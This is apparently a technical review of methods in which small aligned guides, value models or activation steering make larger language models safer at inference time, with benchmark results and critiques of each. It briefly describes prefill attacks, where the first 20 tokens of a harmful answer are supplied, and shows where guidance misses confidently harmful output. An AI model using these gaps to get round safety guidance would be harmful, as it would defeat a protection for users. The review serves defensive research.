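| Models (guide and base) | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Proxy-tuning | Aligned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
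| OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 34.1 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 53.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B and 14B | 74.1 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

Proxy-tuning did better than Nudging in this study, the reverse of Fei and colleagues' finding. With OLMo 2, the nudged model scored only two points higher than the guide and 24 points lower than the directly aligned model. At the lower threshold it scored 45.7, less than the guide alone. With Qwen 3, alignment itself added only about eight points, so there was little improvement for either method to reproduce. The study did not test safety.

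Hammal and colleagues also question whether uncertainty is the right signal. A base model may split its probability between "frameworks like" and "frameworks such as" because both are good English, and Nudging would treat that split as a need for help. Other methods use different signals. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the entropy of the predictions, and *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the guide's confidence.

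Nudging and proxy-tuning are more closely related than they look. Hammal and colleagues describe both with one procedure. The large model draws a token *v*, rejects it with probability μ<sub>v</sub>, and lets the guide write a token in its place if it does. In Nudging, μ<sub>v</sub> is one for every token when the large model's top probability is below the threshold, and zero otherwise. Proxy-tuning corresponds to

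$$
\mu_v = \frac{p_v + \rho\,g_v - s_v}{p_v}
$$

where *p* is the large model's probability, *g* the guide's, *s* the probability that proxy-tuning would give, and ρ the overall chance that the guide writes the token. The large model then contributes *s*<sub>v</sub> − ρ*g*<sub>v</sub> to the probability of token *v* and the guide contributes ρ*g*<sub>v</sub>, which adds up to *s*<sub>v</sub>. This works only if some value of ρ keeps every μ<sub>v</sub> between zero and one, which is not always possible.

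In the worked example, the guide would have to write the first token at least 96% of the time for the harmful request and at least 36% for the factual question to match proxy-tuning at normal strength. Proxy-tuning therefore gives the guide much more control over the refusal than over the fact, even though the base model is confident in both cases. Nudging can't make that distinction because it depends only on the base model's confidence.

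### Drafting the whole opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* describes Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small aligned model drafts a response and the large base model determines how much of the draft is kept. The small model's text therefore forms one continuous passage at the start of the response. The small model, Pilot-3B, is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct further trained on preferred and rejected responses to about 31,000 general prompts, none of them about mathematics or code.

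The base model reads the draft and computes the probability it would have given each token. The handover comes at the first position *i* where the geometric mean over the last six tokens reaches 0.8:

$$
\left(\prod_{j=i-5}^{i} p_{\text{large}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right)^{1/6} \ge 0.8
$$

The base model keeps the draft up to that point and writes the rest without further correction. Since 0.8 to the sixth power is about 0.26, a single token to which the base model gave a probability below 26% delays the handover until that token has left the window. The guide therefore keeps writing until the base model assigns high probability to the guide's recent tokens.

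The table compares several methods on Llama-3-70B. The harmless and helpful columns show how often a reward model scored the method's response above a reference response on the two halves of HH-RLHF. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge the general quality of conversations.

| Method | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 46.98 | 73.00 | 5.25 |
| ARGS | 25.08 | 36.57 | 2.22 |
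| Aligner | 87.76 | 89.64 | 5.31 |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 98.19 | 94.86 | 7.06 |

Weak-to-Strong Decoding greatly improved both harmlessness and helpfulness. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 82.18%, and the share of HumanEval Python problems the model solved rose from 54.27% to 56.10%, a gain of three problems. The results for Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B were similar. This is the strongest evidence that guidance can make a model more harmless without making it less helpful.

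Aligner, which uses another model to rewrite the finished response, also improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS, which uses a reward model to influence the choice of each token, lowered both. According to *Well Begun is Half Done*, influencing each token this way makes text less coherent. The collapse in ARGS's MT-Bench score supports that explanation, so its results seem to reflect a general loss of quality rather than a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The drops were smaller with Gemma-2-27B, where harmlessness fell by four points and helpfulness by ten.

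How much credit the pair deserves for these results depends on how much of each response Pilot-3B wrote. Drafts could run to 512 tokens, which was also the limit for a complete response on HH-RLHF, so Pilot-3B could have written some entire responses. The scores suggest that it wrote most of the text being judged. Alone, the three base models scored between 38% and 48% for harmlessness and between 55% and 73% for helpfulness. With Pilot-3B, all three scored about 98% for harmlessness and 95% for helpfulness. If the base models had written much of the text, some of the large differences between their scores should have remained.

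The handover also came late on other open-ended prompts. In a sample of 100 AlpacaEval 2 responses, 57 switched from Pilot-3B to the 70B model in the middle of a detailed answer, and 33 switched during the analysis of the question. Stricter handover rules, which leave more of the response to Pilot-3B, raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores. The researchers warn that a draft model alone would do worse than the pair, but their main comparison includes seven other approaches and not Pilot-3B alone. Without that baseline, the harmlessness and helpfulness scores can't show that the 70B model added anything.

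On GSM8K, by contrast, most handovers came early, so the large model did most of the reasoning. Pilot-3B scored 77.26% alone, about five points lower than with the large model. When Pilot-3B guided Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model that scored 33.59% alone, its openings helped little, and the pair reached only 39.12%.

The unchanged GSM8K score is therefore good evidence that a short aligned opening does not reduce accuracy in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that guidance can replace direct alignment, because the prompts included four worked examples, which showed the base model how to answer even without a guide. Fei and colleagues gave the same model no examples, and it scored 39.7%. The comparison also leaves out a directly aligned 70B model.

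The 98% safety win rate measures how often the response beat the reference, not how often it was harmless. About 2,200 of Pilot-3B's training prompts came from HH-RLHF's training set, so the test requests were similar to some it had trained on. The high helpfulness score makes blanket refusal very unlikely, but a test such as XSTest would better show whether the system refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

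### When more help goes with worse answers

The results with newer models suggest that Nudging's performance depends heavily on which models an operator combines. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested combinations of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks. Some combinations scored well above the unaided base model and others well below it. Qwen guides made Qwen base models worse on all six benchmarks and had mixed results with other families. Llama and Gemma guides did about as well with other families as with their own.

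Pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest but not on the other three benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, Gan and colleagues treat a rate above 20% as a warning. They attribute the correlation to the guide often being unreliable at the same points as the base model. A wrong word from the guide makes the following text harder to predict, which triggers more interventions. In one example, the guide writes a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, and the pair ends with a wrong answer and an intervention rate of 28%.

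The correlation doesn't establish that chain of events, because a pair may need many interventions when the task is hard for the base model, and the answers would then be worse anyway. If too many interventions were the problem, limiting them should help. Gan and colleagues limited them by rejecting all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%. The table shows the share of problems solved in a sample of 100 from GSM8K.

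| Guide and base model | Nudging (%) | Nudging with a cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 58 |

The cap lowered every score, so even the pairs with high intervention rates were getting useful help. The last pair lost the most, although its average rate was only about 10%, probably because guidance is concentrated at the start of a response. Two interventions in the first ten tokens is already a rate of 20%, so a cap can block help where it matters most.

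Gan and colleagues also tried to predict which pairs would work by measuring how often the guide's word was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. They found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark, but with only nine pairs, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Blending the two predictions

Their method, BlendIn, consults the guide at the same points as Nudging, when the base model's top probability is below 0.4. Instead of accepting the guide's word outright, it averages the two models' predictions and picks the most probable token:

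$$
p_{\text{blend}} = m\,p_{\text{guide}} + (1-m)\,p_{\text{large}}, \qquad
m = \frac{g}{b+g} + 0.1\,p_{\text{large}}(t)
$$

Here *g* and *b* are the top probabilities of the guide and the base model, and *t* is the guide's most probable token. The weight *m* can't exceed one. The last term gives the guide slightly more influence when the base model also gives *t* a reasonable probability.

The rule averages less than it seems to. When each model gives almost no probability to the other's top token, the guide's top token scores *g*²/(*b* + *g*) and the base model's scores *b*²/(*b* + *g*), so the more confident model determines the choice. Blending matters mainly when the predictions overlap, because a token that both models consider likely can outscore both top tokens. Confidence is also only a rough sign of quality, because a guide can give a high probability to a wrong token.

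BlendIn's largest reported gain, 50% on XSTest, is misleading, as the table shows. Each cell gives accuracy with Nudging, then with BlendIn.

| Guide and base model | GSM8K, full set (%) | TruthfulQA, full set (%) | XSTest, 100 prompts (%) | XSTest, full set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29 → 29 | 46 → 47 | 3 → 4 | 52 → 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 50 | 44 → 44 | 2 → 2 | 47 → 48 |
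| Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B | 59 → 59 | 48 → 48 | 10 → 15 | 90 → 90 |

The 50% gain is an increase from 10 correct responses to 15, and it disappears on the full set. The remaining gains on XSTest are one or two points, with a margin of error of about six. Chance can't explain why the last pair scored 10% on a random sample and 90% on the whole test, so the two columns probably use different scoring. The GSM8K results are also inconsistent. The Qwen and Llama pair's score on the full set at BlendIn's default settings is 12% in an appendix but 29% in the main results.

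These XSTest scores don't show whether BlendIn changes the balance between helping and refusing, because a single accuracy score combines mistaken refusals with harmful answers. The safety part of just-eval-instruct measures harm separately, but Gan and colleagues used it to examine Nudging, not to compare it with BlendIn. Their finding that intervention rates can reveal a bad pair of models is more useful than the method itself, since an operator can measure the rate on a small set of prompts.

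### Guiding a specialised model

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), the same researchers then studied models that had already learned to follow instructions but had lost some of their safety while training for a particular field. These models specialise in mathematics, programming and medicine, and have 4 to 7 billion parameters. The guides are general-purpose models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the study does not test a small model guiding a larger one. It does test what happens when a guide knows less about the subject than the model it guides.

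Gan and colleagues argue that the specialist has knowledge of its field that the guide lacks, while the guide has better safety training. If so, the guide would be unreliable wherever the next word depends on specialised knowledge, including when deciding that an answer is complete. They tested this by applying BlendIn to Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with four guides. The table gives results on GSM8K, where the scoring program takes the last number in a response as the answer. An answer is "buried" if the correct number appears earlier in the response instead.

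| Guide | Correct (%) | Correct but buried (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 11.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 16.5 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.8 | 16.7 | 92.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 76.5 | 16.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 61.3 | 89.0 |

With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by 51 points, but the responses contained the correct number almost as often as before. The model solved the problem and then kept writing until some other number came last. Longer responses are more likely to contain the correct number by chance, so these counts slightly overstate how often the model solved the problem. Even so, the guide overrode little mathematical knowledge, and accuracy fell mainly because the model didn't stop after answering.

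The cause of that failure is less clear. Gan and colleagues say that the guide's preference for continuing outweighs the base model's decision to end. But BlendIn leaves a token alone when the base model is confident, so the guide should not override a confident decision to stop. With three of the guides, the text continued after an end marker in about 99% of responses, yet only one of those guides did serious damage. The way the software handled different models' end markers may be part of the explanation.

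They also point out that a specialised model can be confident while writing something harmful, such as working malware or a dangerous drug recommendation, which neither Nudging nor BlendIn would change.

Their remedy, CREST, steers the specialised model's internal activations instead of choosing its tokens. An operator first runs 100 safe and unsafe prompts through both models. These show which layer of the guide best separates safe from unsafe prompts, and provide a matrix *W* that translates the guide's activations into those of the specialised model. They also provide a direction in the specialised model's own activations that distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones. For each request, CREST then takes these steps:

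1. The specialised model writes a short beginning, 1 to 15 tokens long, without any guidance.
2. CREST compares the activations at that point with the safe direction and computes a threat score *s* between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold τ, the model continues undisturbed.
3. Otherwise, the guide processes the request with a safety instruction in front of it, and also processes the beginning that the specialised model wrote. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction *d* towards a safer response.
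4. CREST adds this direction to the specialised model's activations *h* for the next 50 tokens, and then lets the model finish alone.

The correction is

$$
h \leftarrow h + k\,r\,W d, \qquad k = k_{\max}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-\tau)}}
$$

where *r* is the typical size of the activations. A request that only just reaches the threshold gets half the maximum strength, and a more threatening one gets more. CREST judges the text the model has begun to write, so it can intervene even when the model is confident. It also never changes token probabilities directly, although steering the activations can still affect them.

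The next table compares the methods on safety. CREST used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide throughout, while the other two methods used guides from the same family as the specialised model.

| Test | No guidance | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: insecure code (%, lower is better) | 18 | 17 | 18 | 14 |
| Mathematics model on XSTest: safe responses (%) | 92 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
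| Medicine: unsafe requests refused (%) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

CREST's advantage is clearest for programming, where it produced roughly 14 fewer insecure responses out of 351. It leads Nudging on XSTest by only about five prompts in 450, and the medical model had almost no room for improvement. Steering changed scores for programming, mathematics and medical knowledge by at most one point, so safety improved with very little loss of competence.

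The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the threshold for steering. When Gan and colleagues lowered it so that CREST steered more often, insecure code fell to 10%, but the model solved only 5% of HumanEval problems, compared with about 23% at the normal setting. CREST avoids most of this trade-off by not steering responses to harmless requests.

The medical scores also depended on whether the judge saw the full response. Removing the first few words before judging lowered CREST's refusal rate from 99% to 96%, a drop as large as most of the differences between methods in the table. In 17 of the 24 responses that then looked less safe than the base model's, the removed words contained the refusal, such as "As a medical assistant, I can't".

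CREST took 1.3 times as long as the unguided model on programming requests, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. Fei and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 15% for Nudging, using a version that stores earlier computations instead of repeating them at each handover. However, CREST needs access to the internal activations of both models. Nudging needs only their text and the base model's top probability, so it can work through a commercial interface that provides nothing else.

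## Switching guidance on only when it is needed

A guide that corrects every token intervenes as strongly in a calculation as in a refusal. Nudging and BlendIn avoid some of this interference by applying no guidance when the large model is confident. Other methods use different signals to decide when the guide should act, and the choice of signal affects both how reliably the pair refuses harmful requests and how much competence it keeps.

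### Why a single strength can fail

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) trained TinyLlama-1.1B to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, then used it to guide Llama-2-13b-chat. Llama-2-13b-chat was already aligned and resisted the HEx-PHI requests when asked directly. But its safety was shallow, and it gave a harmful response 32% of the time when the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

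The simplest version of the method takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, with weight α on the guide. Raising α severely lowered the GSM8K score. At a low α, the pair kept its mathematical ability but did not recover from a harmful beginning as the guide tends to.

The worked example shows how this can happen. If the software always picks the most probable token, the pair refuses the harmful request only when α is above about 0.51 and answers the factual question correctly only when α is below about 0.42, so no single value of α does both.

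Proxy-tuning might have lost less, since its subtraction would have removed much of TinyLlama's weakness in mathematics.

### Disagreement as a warning

Wang and colleagues solve this by switching between two settings. In their full method, SSD, the guide drafts three tokens at a time and the large model checks them in a single pass, as in speculative decoding. After every seven tokens, SSD computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the guide drafted and the blend also chose. The ratio is high on ordinary requests, because both models tend to help, and drops on harmful ones, because the guide tends to refuse while the large model may comply.

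- When the ratio is high, SSD chooses among tokens that rank highly under both models (the intersection), with α at 0.3. If none of the large model's top few tokens is among them, SSD uses the large model's own list, so the guide can't exclude a word merely because it doesn't know it.
- When the ratio is low, SSD chooses among the ten most probable tokens of either model (the union), with α at 0.8. Refusal words can then enter even if the large model considers them very unlikely.

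With the numbers from the worked example, the first setting gives the right answer a probability of 57% and the second gives the refusal 78%.

The next table covers four large models. "Tuned" means the researchers trained the large model itself to recover from harmful beginnings, which they did not do for the 13B model. TinyLlama guided the first three models, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct guided the last.

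| Large model | Harmful after 20 supplied tokens, alone / SSD / tuned (%) | GSM8K, alone / SSD / tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 34.2 / 5.8 / 4.5 | 15.9 / 13.7 / 11.6 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 32.4 / 5.5 / – | 32.3 / 26.5 / – |
| Vicuna-7b | 68.8 / 10.3 / 26.7 | 24.6 / 22.4 / 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 / 5.9 / 1.5 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 10.3 |

SSD transferred most of the guide's deeper safety to models about 6 to 12 times its size. The researchers call the models' usefulness "largely intact", which is fair for open-ended instructions, where Llama-2-13b-chat's helpfulness rating fell from 4.40 to 4.36 out of 5. But the same model lost almost a fifth of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers say they scored GSM8K with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, so these figures may not be shares of correct answers.

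Direct tuning did much more damage, especially to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model's helpfulness rating also fell, from 4.23 to 3.44, so the tuning seems to have harmed it generally. SSD is therefore the better of the two, but this doesn't show that guidance beats well-designed alignment training.

The over-refusal result is encouraging, though the researchers tested only one model. According to an automatic judge, Llama-2-7b-chat wrongly refused 20.0% of the safe XSTest prompts without SSD and 20.8% with it, a difference of two prompts. The tuned version refused 29.6%. A count based on refusal phrases showed a larger rise under SSD, from 26.8% to 30.4%.

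SSD also cut the average time per token, by 29% for the 13B model and by about 10% for the 7B models. But the unguided models ran without speculative decoding, so this comparison favours SSD.

Two models can disagree for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that SSD did worse than some rival defences on other adversarial tests of Vicuna because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. A hard problem could also cause disagreement, because the guide would often draft the wrong token, and SSD would then give the guide 80% of the weight on the problems where it is least reliable.

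Disagreement between the two models would be harder to use as a signal if the large model were a base model. Base models often don't treat a request as something to answer, so they would disagree with an aligned guide even on harmless questions. All the large models in these tests already followed instructions, and none had more than 13 billion parameters.

### Acting only when the guide is confident

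Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, guide the large model with a three-layer network of about 4 million parameters instead of a language model. Their method, MARA, goes through the large model's most probable next tokens in order. The network uses the large model's internal state to accept or reject each candidate until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the last one goes into the text. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the network accepted the first candidate between 66% and 74% of the time.

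The network learns from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and the balance between them matters a lot. The table gives results on BeaverTails for Mistral-7B-v0.1, an instruction-tuned model. Each figure is the percentage of prompts where guidance raised the score minus the percentage where it lowered it.

| Weight on helpfulness : harmlessness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined |
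|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | +37.3 | −22.6 | +7.3 |
| 2 : 1 | −2.7 | +37.2 | +17.4 |
| 1 : 1 | −19.7 | +48.7 | +14.4 |
| 0 : 1 | −34.3 | +51.6 | +8.6 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the 2:1 weighting for the Mistral models because they thought those models leaned too far towards safety. MARA runs its network at every token, whatever the weighting.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* questions whether the network has a useful opinion that often. Its choice between accepting and rejecting has a maximum entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a coin toss. Across ordinary and harmful requests, the measured entropy was close to that maximum at most tokens. The proposed remedy, TUSA, keeps the same network but computes a score at each token to decide whether its verdict should count:

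$$
R = (\ln 2 - H) \times S
$$

*H* is the network's entropy, so the bracket measures its confidence. The bracket is 0.37 when the network is 90% confident and 0.02 when it is 60% confident. *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how rare the word is in a large collection of documents, so words such as "the" and "of" score low and words such as "trafficking" score high. If *R* falls below a threshold, the large model's token stays.

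The threshold is a multiple of the average of the last ten scores, so it changes during generation. The guide therefore never switches off completely, since some tokens will always stand out from their neighbours. TUSA used the network for 27% to 67% of tokens, depending on the model and the test.

The results on BeaverTails depend heavily on the large model.

| Large model | Against MARA, helpfulness / harmlessness | Against no guidance, helpfulness / harmlessness |
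|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +28.3 / −11.6 | +10.6 / +22.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +28.9 / −19.6 | +5.3 / +15.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +7.1 / −10.1 | +7.1 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.0 / +12.6 | +22.3 / −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.0 / −0.6 | +19.1 / +12.9 |

On the first two Mistral models, consulting the guide less often made responses much more helpful and noticeably less harmless than MARA's. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made them less helpful and more harmless. Both results make sense if TUSA moves responses partway back towards the unguided model's. MARA had made Mistral-7B-v0.1 more harmless and slightly less helpful, so weaker guidance restores some helpfulness but loses some harmlessness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two columns together imply that constant guidance had made the model less harmless and that TUSA undid most of that change.

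Selective guidance compares more favourably with no guidance. Three of the five models improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so selective guidance does more than trade one for the other. It is less clear whether it beats MARA with a different balance of rewards. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, a weighting between 2:1 and 1:0 might have produced similar scores, but neither team tried one.

### How a combined score hides the exchange

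TUSA's main results use a combined preference score, on which it beat MARA by 8.4 points on Mistral-7B-v0.1 and 4.7 on Mistral-7B-v0.2. A response wins only if it is both more helpful and more harmless than its rival, and loses only if it is worse on both. Everything else is a tie. The researchers chose this rule so that a model could not win simply by refusing.

The rule also makes trade-offs disappear. Let *a* be the share of responses that are better on both measures, *b* the share that are worse on both, *c* the share that are more helpful but less harmless, and *d* the share that are more harmless but less helpful. If no individual scores are equal, then

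$$
\text{helpfulness} = a + c - b - d, \qquad \text{harmlessness} = a + d - b - c, \qquad \text{combined} = a - b
$$

The combined score is the average of the other two, and *c* and *d* cancel out. The MARA results above fit this pattern, which is why rewarding only helpfulness and rewarding only harmlessness give almost the same combined score.

For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the sizes of all four groups can be calculated from the published counts. TUSA's response was better than MARA's on both measures in 159 of 700 cases and worse on both in 126. It was less helpful but more harmless in 122 cases. The most common outcome, in 292 cases (42%), was a more helpful but less harmless response, which the combined score counts as a tie.

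Part of this trade-off comes from how helpfulness and harmlessness are defined. The judge of helpfulness comes from the BeaverTails project, so some of the gain in helpfulness may be extra compliance with harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, where most requests are ordinary, TUSA scored higher than MARA by an average of 4.4 points for helpfulness and 5.3 for harmlessness. This gain is smaller than the Mistral models' gain on BeaverTails, but it is closer to helpfulness as this report uses the word.

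The evaluation used the same reward models that had trained the network. When GPT-4 scored responses to another set of harmful prompts, the tradeoff was the same but smaller, with helpfulness up by 25.8 points instead of 36.2 and harmlessness down by 2.0 instead of 5.5.

The choice of tokens mattered, because TUSA's combined score on BeaverTails was on average 12.2 points better than when the researchers consulted the network equally often but at random positions. TUSA saved almost no time, however, because running the large model took 94% of the total.

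### Acting when the large model is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* bases the decision on the large model's uncertainty, as Nudging does, but it doesn't replace the large model's words with a guide's. Its method, SIA, uses a value model, which predicts how good a response will turn out to be from what exists so far. At uncertain positions, the value model scores the ten most probable tokens, and the probabilities become

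$$
p(\text{next token}) \propto p_{\text{large}}(\text{next token})\,e^{\beta V}
$$

where *V* is the predicted value after adding the token and β sets the strength. SIA measures uncertainty by the entropy of the large model's predictions. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

Training such a value model is difficult because the available rewards apply to whole responses. An earlier approach trained the model to predict the final reward at every token, which made its values almost uniform after the opening. SIA requires only that the average of the token values over a response match the reward. When the researchers inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through responses, the new model's values dropped far more sharply at the phrase than the earlier model's did.

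They then compared four ways of choosing which tokens to steer, using Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B:

- Random selection did worse than entropy throughout, so steering fewer tokens is not enough by itself.
- Steering only the first tokens worked well for harmful requests when the share of steered tokens was small, but poorly for ordinary instructions.
- Attention, measured by how far back in the text the model was looking, gave inconsistent results.
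- Entropy gave the best results across nearly the whole range of shares.

On harmful requests, the positions selected by entropy were mostly early in the response, and on ordinary requests they were more evenly spread. This fits the evidence that a refusal depends on its opening, while a good answer depends on much more of the response. Entropy was also higher on harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more guidance on them.

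In the main experiments, most models did best when SIA steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. The next table compares selective steering with steering every token. The scores come from an independent reward model and have no fixed scale, but higher is better. The value models here were the same size as the models they steered.

| Model and test | Base | Every token | Selective | Aligned directly |
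|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −10.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 3.7 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 2.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | −23.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | −12.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

For the Qwen models, steering fewer tokens reduced harmlessness very little and made ordinary answers slightly better than those of the directly aligned models. The Qwen base models already had some tendency to refuse harmful requests. In one printed example, the Qwen3-4B base model declined a request for hacking instructions without any guidance, introducing itself as an AI programmed by OpenAI.

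For Llama-3.2-3B, selective steering closed 88% of the gap on HEx-PHI but only 59% on AlpacaEval, which fits the usual pattern of refusals transferring better than competence. The researchers attribute the lower AlpacaEval figure to the base model, which often repeats itself or copies the prompt. But when GPT-4o judged responses from the same models, the figures were 51% on HEx-PHI and 67% on AlpacaEval, so whether harmlessness transfers more easily can depend on the judge. GPT-4o gave one overall score for harmlessness, accuracy and detail, so a harmless but incoherent response probably scored badly.

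Smaller value models also worked. A 4B value model steered Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and a 3B one steered Llama-3.1-8B. The best results often came from steering an even smaller share of tokens. This may mean that a weak value model should steer fewer tokens, or that stronger base models need less guidance.

Selective steering also made it possible to use a higher steering strength, β. When SIA steered every token, raising β sometimes made the Qwen models' answers to ordinary instructions much worse. When it steered fewer tokens, higher values of β gave better results than full steering could.

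### Measuring the behaviour directly

A later paper, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on entropy as a general signal for when to steer. It compared several signals while holding the correction and the share of steered tokens fixed. The correction was a vector added to the model's internal activations, with no guide model involved. It made text less toxic in one task and more fearful or sad in the others.

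Eshraghi and colleagues' own signal measures how far the activations at each token already point towards the desired behaviour, and they steer the tokens where it is lowest. A second version also keeps a running average of recent misalignment, so lasting misalignment triggers more steering than a brief lapse. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, both versions changed the model's behaviour two to three times as much as entropy or random selection did. They explain that entropy is only loosely related to the behaviour they wanted to change. They took only the entropy signal from SIA, without its value model.

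They also measured how much the toxicity correction worsens ordinary answers by applying it to Gemma-2-2B on AlpacaEval. The win rate is against the unsteered model. Perplexity, where lower values mean more fluent text, was 23.0 without steering.

| Choice of tokens | Win rate at 20 / 50 / 80% of tokens | Perplexity at 20 / 50 / 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.0 / 50.1 / 43.5 | 25.6 / 30.2 / 39.9 |
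| High entropy | 58.6 / 54.0 / 47.1 | 24.8 / 28.1 / 36.2 |
| Least aligned | 53.0 / 57.1 / 52.2 | 23.1 / 24.5 / 27.8 |
| Least aligned, with running average | 52.5 / 56.2 / 51.0 | 22.8 / 23.9 / 26.5 |

Steering every token made ordinary answers clearly worse, with a win rate of 43.2% and a perplexity of 41.2. Entropy had the highest win rate at 20%, but its effect on toxicity was among the weakest there, and a weaker correction does less damage to answers.

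The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. SIA chooses among tokens to which the large model already assigns high probability, and this choice matters most when several tokens are plausible, meaning entropy is high. Adding a vector to the activations can change the text even when entropy is low. SIA's researchers also did not compare entropy with any signal that measures the behaviour itself.

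### When the large model is confidently harmful

Uncertainty is least useful as a trigger for guidance when the base model is confident in a harmful choice. In the worked example, the large base model complies with a probability of 98%, which gives an entropy of about 0.10. Even if the other 2% were spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, the entropy would be only 0.33, far below SIA's usual threshold of 1.0. SIA would therefore not intervene, and neither would Nudging or BlendIn. SIA's researchers acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later, and that uncertain positions may be unrelated to safety.

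Real models often spread probability over more wordings than this. A base model might be certain to comply but split its probability among "Sure", "Here" and "First". The entropy could then be high enough to bring in the value model, but the value model can start a refusal only if a suitable word is among the ten most probable tokens.

TUSA depends on the guide's confidence instead of the large model's, which should help. But its published settings keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% probability. When one token has 98%, it is the only candidate, so the network cannot replace it. The rarity score is another difficulty, because refusals usually begin with common words. In the paper's sample refusal, the large model wrote "I can't" unaided, and the network first intervened at "assist". Every large model in those tests was instruction-tuned and could start a refusal itself,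 which a base model may not do. The researchers argue that strong confidence can make up for the low rarity of words such as "not" and "never", but they did not test this separately.

SSD would detect the disagreement, but late. It begins in the setting that favours the large model, so in the worked example the pair would start to comply and could not switch until the seventh token. By then, a guide that has learned to refuse only at the start of a response could do little to correct it. SSD's guide could still recover because its training covered that situation.

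Signals from the large model's internal state do not depend on its confidence, so they could detect harmful text that the model would write with high confidence. CREST showed this for specialised models that had lost some of their safety. Eshraghi and colleagues tested toxicity and emotion but not refusals.

A simpler safeguard would keep the guide active for the first few tokens of every response and use a selective signal afterwards. SIA's comparison supports keeping the guide active at the start, since steering by position worked well on harmful requests. But a guide that acts on every opening can also cause the larger model to refuse any harmless request, so the result would depend on how well the guide distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.
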